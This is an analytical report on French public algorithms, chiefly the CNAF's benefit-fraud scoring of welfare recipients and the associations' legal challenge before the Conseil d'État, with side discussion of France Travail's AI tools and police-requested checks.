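France Travail publicly presents its AI mostly as support. AFP described three of the tools, ChatFT, CoachFT and MatchFT, in Boursorama's *Chez France Travail, l'IA s'installe, pour les agents et les demandeurs d'emploi* (2026). Management says they should let staff concentrate on human relations and help more people back into work. According to franceinfo's *France Travail utilise l'intelligence artificielle pour faciliter le retour à l'emploi* (2026), MatchFT identifies suitable profiles, and the rate of entry into training rose by 17% in six test regions.

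This result is promising, but it concerns training, not jobs. Training can also rise for other reasons, such as a larger budget, so the result would mean more if it were compared with the change in similar regions without the tool. The deputy Thierry Frappé gave a less favourable picture in a written question to the government, *Pertinence des recommandations algorithmiques de France Travail*. It cites press reports of people with five years of higher education who received suggestions for seasonal jobs unrelated to their careers. These anecdotes show that the recommendations can be poor, but not how often they are.

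The service says it wants to "réinvestir du temps dans l'accompagnement" (reinvest time in supporting people), but in the June document on checks it counts the time saved towards doing more checks. Both may be true of different teams, but together they make it hard to accept the general claim that AI frees up time for support.

The two kinds of tool may also affect each other, because the targeting model takes into account which of the service's programmes people use and how much. For example, if a matching tool rarely suggests training to older people, their files will show less activity. If the model treated low activity as a warning sign, older people would then face more checks partly because the service had offered them less training.

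Staff representatives objected to this mixture of help and suspicion before the 2026 disclosures. The union Solidaires complained in an August 2024 leaflet, *IA et algorithme de profilage*, that algorithms gave jobseekers a score "de suspicion ou d'employabilité" (of suspicion or employability). It quoted a May 2024 management file on the aim of helping to reach full employment by 2027. That goal is general enough to fit a tool for finding people who need training as well as one for finding people to punish.

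### Health insurance and university admissions

La Quadrature du Net has also investigated algorithms at the national health-insurance fund (CNAM) and the national old-age insurance fund (CNAV), according to Waag's *La Quadrature du Net — France Contrôle*, an entry in an online resource list. The entry mentions a "score de suspicion" for flagging benefit claimants but gives no variables, training data or results for either fund, so it does not support any conclusion about whom the health-insurance score disadvantages.

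On Parcoursup, the national admissions platform, each higher-education course ranks its own applicants by local criteria, and the platform uses those rankings to make offers. An investigator with full access to the platform's code still could not tell whether a particular course favours pupils from certain schools. They would need the course's criteria, the weight given to each, and the resulting rankings.

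## What the courts, the ombudsman and campaigners have done

*Fighting in the Dark* came out around the start of 2024, months before anyone challenged the CNAF's scoring at the Conseil d'État. Its interviews help explain why associations, rather than recipients, later brought the case. Recipients who were afraid even to ask how the algorithm had treated them would have exposed themselves far more by suing in their own names. The associations challenged the scoring as a whole, so the case did not depend on a recipient coming forward.

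AlgorithmWatch published the article, and Saliou was a fellow there in 2023. Two years later, it joined the case against the CNAF. That is no reason to doubt the interviews, but what AlgorithmWatch publishes on the subject now comes from an organisation that has taken a side in court.

### From an open letter to a lawsuit

On 6 February 2024, more than twenty associations expressed "vive inquiétude" (deep concern) about the targeting algorithm in an open letter to the prime minister, *Lettre ouverte à Gabriel Attal, Premier ministre* (2024). They also complained about how the CAF treated recipients more generally. A deputy then raised the letter in a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale. She added that Stéphane Troussel, head of the council of the Seine-Saint-Denis département, had referred the matter to the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman,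 on the basis of Le Monde's investigation. In her view, neither the government nor the CAF had acted.

The associations next asked the CNAF's director to revoke the decision to score recipients, but got no answer. Under French administrative law, two months of silence on such a request normally counts as a refusal. According to the application that Amnesty International published in English, the refusal arose on 16 September 2024, so the request probably reached the fund in mid-July.

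The refusal gave the associations a decision they could challenge in court. The scoring dates from about 2010, and the application describes the decision behind it as "revealed in various documents and communications". But an administration must repeal an unlawful regulation on request, however old the regulation, and a court can review a refusal to do so.

Fifteen organisations filed case 498440 on 15 October 2024. Besides La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty's French section, they included APF France handicap, which represents disabled people, the migrants' rights group Gisti, a housing foundation, a lawyers' union and ANAS, the national association of social workers. In Amnesty International's statement on the case, *France* (2024), secretary general Agnès Callamard said that such systems "flatten the realities of people's lives". She objects to scoring in social protection everywhere, while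 the judges have to decide whether this fund may keep its system.

The Défenseur des droits submitted observations to the court in October 2025. The CNAF replied to them, and to the plaintiffs, in a brief of 20 January 2026. On the same day, La Quadrature du Net announced in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that ten more organisations had joined the case, including AlgorithmWatch and the trade union confederation CGT. It called them "new plaintiffs" in the announcement, but in a later court filing it called the CGT and those who joined with it "intervenantes", meaning that they support the existing claim rather than bringing their own.

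### A thousand scores for every check

In a brief that ANAS put online, the plaintiffs mainly argue that the data processing is disproportionate to its purpose of combating overpayments. This argument does not depend on discrimination. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to use only the personal data that its purpose requires. It also makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complies, so the CNAF has to justify its use of the data.

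The scale of the processing helps the plaintiffs' case. The CAF score every household each month, which produces about 166 million scores a year, roughly a thousand for each of the 166,000 checks that the scores led to in 2024. The CNAF can answer that it has few inspectors and that overpayments cost public money. In an April 2026 press kit, it also presented the model as a way to pay people the right amount, which includes finding money owed to them, although the model predicts only overpayments.

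Whether the score is necessary depends on how much better it finds large overpayments than random selection does. In the random sample on which the CNAF built its current model, 18% of files had a large overpayment. At that rate, 166,000 random checks by the CAF would find about 30,000. If score-led checks found one in 36% of files, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would find about 60,000, so the fund would gain an additional 30,000 by profiling every household. A judge could reasonably decide either way on whether that gain justifies the profiling, but would need the real rate.

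The benefit of the score may also be shrinking. The CNAF reports that recipients now validate 96% of pre-filled declarations without asking for a change. Uncorrected declarations can still be wrong, but if pre-filling prevents as many mistakes as the CNAF hopes, there will be fewer left to find using the score. The CNAF could reply that the remaining errors are harder to spot without the score.

### Whether the score makes the decision

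Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The plaintiffs argue that the scoring breaches this article. The CAF, however, describe the algorithm as a decision aid for controllers, and the CNAF stresses that staff carry out the checks.

The plaintiffs' answer relies on the SCHUFA judgment, which the Court of Justice of the European Union gave in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant who had a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-information agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have little protection, because the lender could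 not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so.

The judgment would cover the CAF only if inspectors relied heavily on the score. In the German case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Under the CNAF's 2018 model, by contrast, 37% of the files with the highest scores went a year without a check. This difference favours the fund, but the plaintiffs can still argue that a score may weigh heavily without settling every case, particularly when it determines which files inspectors see.

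They also have to show that selection for a check affects people significantly. Refusing a loan settles whether someone gets the money, whereas a check only opens an inquiry, which may end with no change or even with a payment to the household. But a home visit, with questions about who lives there and how they support themselves, is a serious intrusion even when the inspector finds nothing. SCHUFA would be easier to apply to those visits than to a letter asking for a missing payslip.

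Even if the Conseil d'État accepted the comparison with SCHUFA, the CNAF would not necessarily lose, because Article 22 lets national law authorise automated decisions if that law includes suitable safeguards. French law authorises some automated administrative decisions, on conditions that include telling the person that an algorithm was involved. The dispute would then be about whether the CAF had met those conditions.

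### Who has to prove discrimination

The plaintiffs must first present facts that suggest discrimination, under the approach that the Conseil d'État set out in *Perreux* (2009), a case about a judicial appointment. The administration must then show that objective reasons unrelated to discrimination explain its decision. If the judges are still in doubt, they can order either side to produce documents.

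This matters because the CNAF holds most of the evidence, including any figures by group. An administration that withholds such evidence risks having a court accept the allegation against it. In *Barel* (1954), several candidates barred from a civil-service examination alleged that a minister had excluded them for their political opinions. He refused to hand over the files that explained his decision, so the Conseil d'État treated the allegation as established.

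The plaintiffs have one internal document, the CNAF's 2025 study, which La Quadrature du Net obtained. The coalition included it in a brief to the court in December 2025 and treats it as an admission that the algorithm has discriminatory effects. If that reading is accurate, the study would be valuable evidence because it comes from the fund itself and concerns outcomes.

The study would not settle the case, however, because the CNAF could accept that the effects are unequal and still argue that they are justified and therefore lawful. If the study measured checks made under the 2018 model, as its date suggests, its findings would also apply more to the people the CAF checked when the associations went to court than to those it checks now.

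In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales*, an April 2026 report on the fight against benefit fraud, the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, described the justification for differences in treatment caused by targeting algorithms as "approximative" (loose). It also called the evaluation of how automation affects the people targeted "défaillante" (deficient). The report covers more than the CNAF, but the criticism fits the CNAF, which published its coefficients without any results by group.

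The ombudsman takes a more moderate position than the plaintiffs, who want the CNAF to withdraw its scoring. The ombudsman's chapter on automation is titled "rationaliser sans discriminer" (rationalise without discriminating), which leaves room for a targeting tool that can be properly justified.

### Direct discrimination

The plaintiffs also allege direct discrimination, including discrimination based on sex. The CNAF answers that sex is not among the variables of the current model. A court can sometimes find direct discrimination without an explicit criterion. The EU court held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. Single parenthood is different because some single parents are fathers, so the argument about mothers is more convincing as a claim of indirect discrimination.

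A variable for the disabled adults' allowance is closer to the situation in *Dekker*, because only disabled people receive it. The 2026 model no longer has that variable, so the plaintiffs have lost what was probably their clearest example.

A discrimination claim based on economic situation is harder for the CNAF to dismiss. French law prohibits discrimination based on particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation, and the model openly uses income and benefit amounts. Not everyone with a low income is vulnerable in the legal sense, but many people on the minimum income would be. However, France's 2008 anti-discrimination law, as amended in 2016, allows differences of treatment in social protection that pass the same justification test as indirect discrimination. Much of the dispute about direct discrimination may therefore also end with the CNAF having to explain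 why the score is necessary.

The CNAF recorded in the minutes of a November 2025 working group that targeting models carried a high risk of litigation across Europe. According to the same minutes, the Council of Europe has called since 2017 for administrations to abandon such models. The group concluded that the CNAF should prefer random selection or at least justify its targeting very rigorously, and that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid.

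### Why the new code did not end the case

The CNAF put the code of its new model online on 15 January 2026. It also had an ethics committee and a charter, and said when presenting these measures that it wanted a strategy based on trust. Minutes published by the CNAF (2025) list the committee's members, who include representatives of two of its critics, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (a human-rights league) and the collective Changer de Cap. Both organisations are also plaintiffs in case 498440, so they evidently did not regard the committee as a substitute for a judgment.

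Publishing the new code addressed only part of the plaintiffs' complaint. They object to the scoring of every recipient and to the use of economic circumstances, both of which continue under the new model. The new code also does not show how the CAF selected people under the 2018 model. According to La Quadrature du Net, the CNAF did not mention the publication in the brief it sent to the court five days later.

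The change of model complicates the judges' task. When an administration refuses to repeal a regulation, the Conseil d'État generally assesses the regulation by the rules in force when it decides the case, an approach it adopted in *Association des Américains accidentels* (2019). If it does the same here, the CNAF may benefit from having dropped some of the most criticised variables. The plaintiffs prepared for a dispute about dates by adding a fallback argument to their reply to the January brief, that the contested decision has become unlawful since the CNAF made it. La Quadrature du Net shared a copy of the reply with Gisti.

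La Quadrature du Net expected the written phase to close at the end of January 2026 and the public hearing to follow in the spring. As of early December 2026, no hearing, judgment or referral to the EU court appears to have been announced. The coalition wants a referral because the judgment would guide courts in every member state. As a court of last resort, the Conseil d'État must refer any question of EU law that it needs to resolve, unless the answer is already clear. It could plausibly refer the question of how far SCHUFA applies to choosing people for checks. A referral would probably add more than a year to the case.

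If the plaintiffs win, the CNAF will have to revoke the scoring, although the judges could give it time to do so. A ruling based on Article 22 alone might let the fund continue scoring with more safeguards. If the judges find the processing disproportionate, however, the fund would find it much harder to fix the problem by changing a few variables.

### Random checks and police requests

Deputies of the Écologiste et social group tried to change the law instead. Their amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have required the CAF to choose whom to check at random unless it had information or facts that might point to fraud. It would also have barred the CAF from considering family situation, household income or receipt of a benefit. This would have ended the scoring in its present form without waiting for the Conseil d'État. In its April 2026 press kit, the CNAF still described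 the score as its tool for targeting checks.

The exception in the amendment is wide because a tip-off counts as information, so the CAF could still have checked people whom others, including the police, had singled out. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net went to court over those checks. It says the police request several thousand a year through the CODAF, departmental anti-fraud committees in which social-security bodies meet police and gendarmes. That is far fewer checks than the score triggers, but the police need only suspect someone of receiving benefits unlawfully and do not have to give reasons.

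The police also give information to the CAF. A former CAF inspector told the association that colleagues commonly phone police contacts to ask what police files contain about a person under investigation, and formalise the exchange afterwards. The files may concern someone who went to the police as a victim. The inspector also described checks on whether recipients really live alone, most of which concern women. Inspectors may note the number plates of cars parked outside the home and ask the police who owns them, in case one belongs to a suspected partner.

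This single witness's account cannot establish how often inspectors do such things. La Quadrature du Net also maintains that police requests particularly target young people from racial minorities and residents of working-class neighbourhoods. It has documented checks on "yellow vest" protesters after their arrest, but these cases concern political activity and do not show a racial pattern. Such a pattern would be harder to test than the CNAF's model, because there are no coefficients to examine when an officer acts on suspicion.

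The social security code permits much of this exchange. It allows judicial authorities to pass on any sign of fraud they find in proceedings, and lets social-security bodies share all "useful" information with one another. La Quadrature du Net says the protocols meant to regulate the exchanges impose no real limits, and is challenging both the protocols and the legislation. It is contesting the legislation through a priority question of constitutionality, which lets a litigant challenge a law already in force. The Conseil d'État has three months to decide whether to send such a question to the Conseil constitutionnel, which alone can strike the provisions down.
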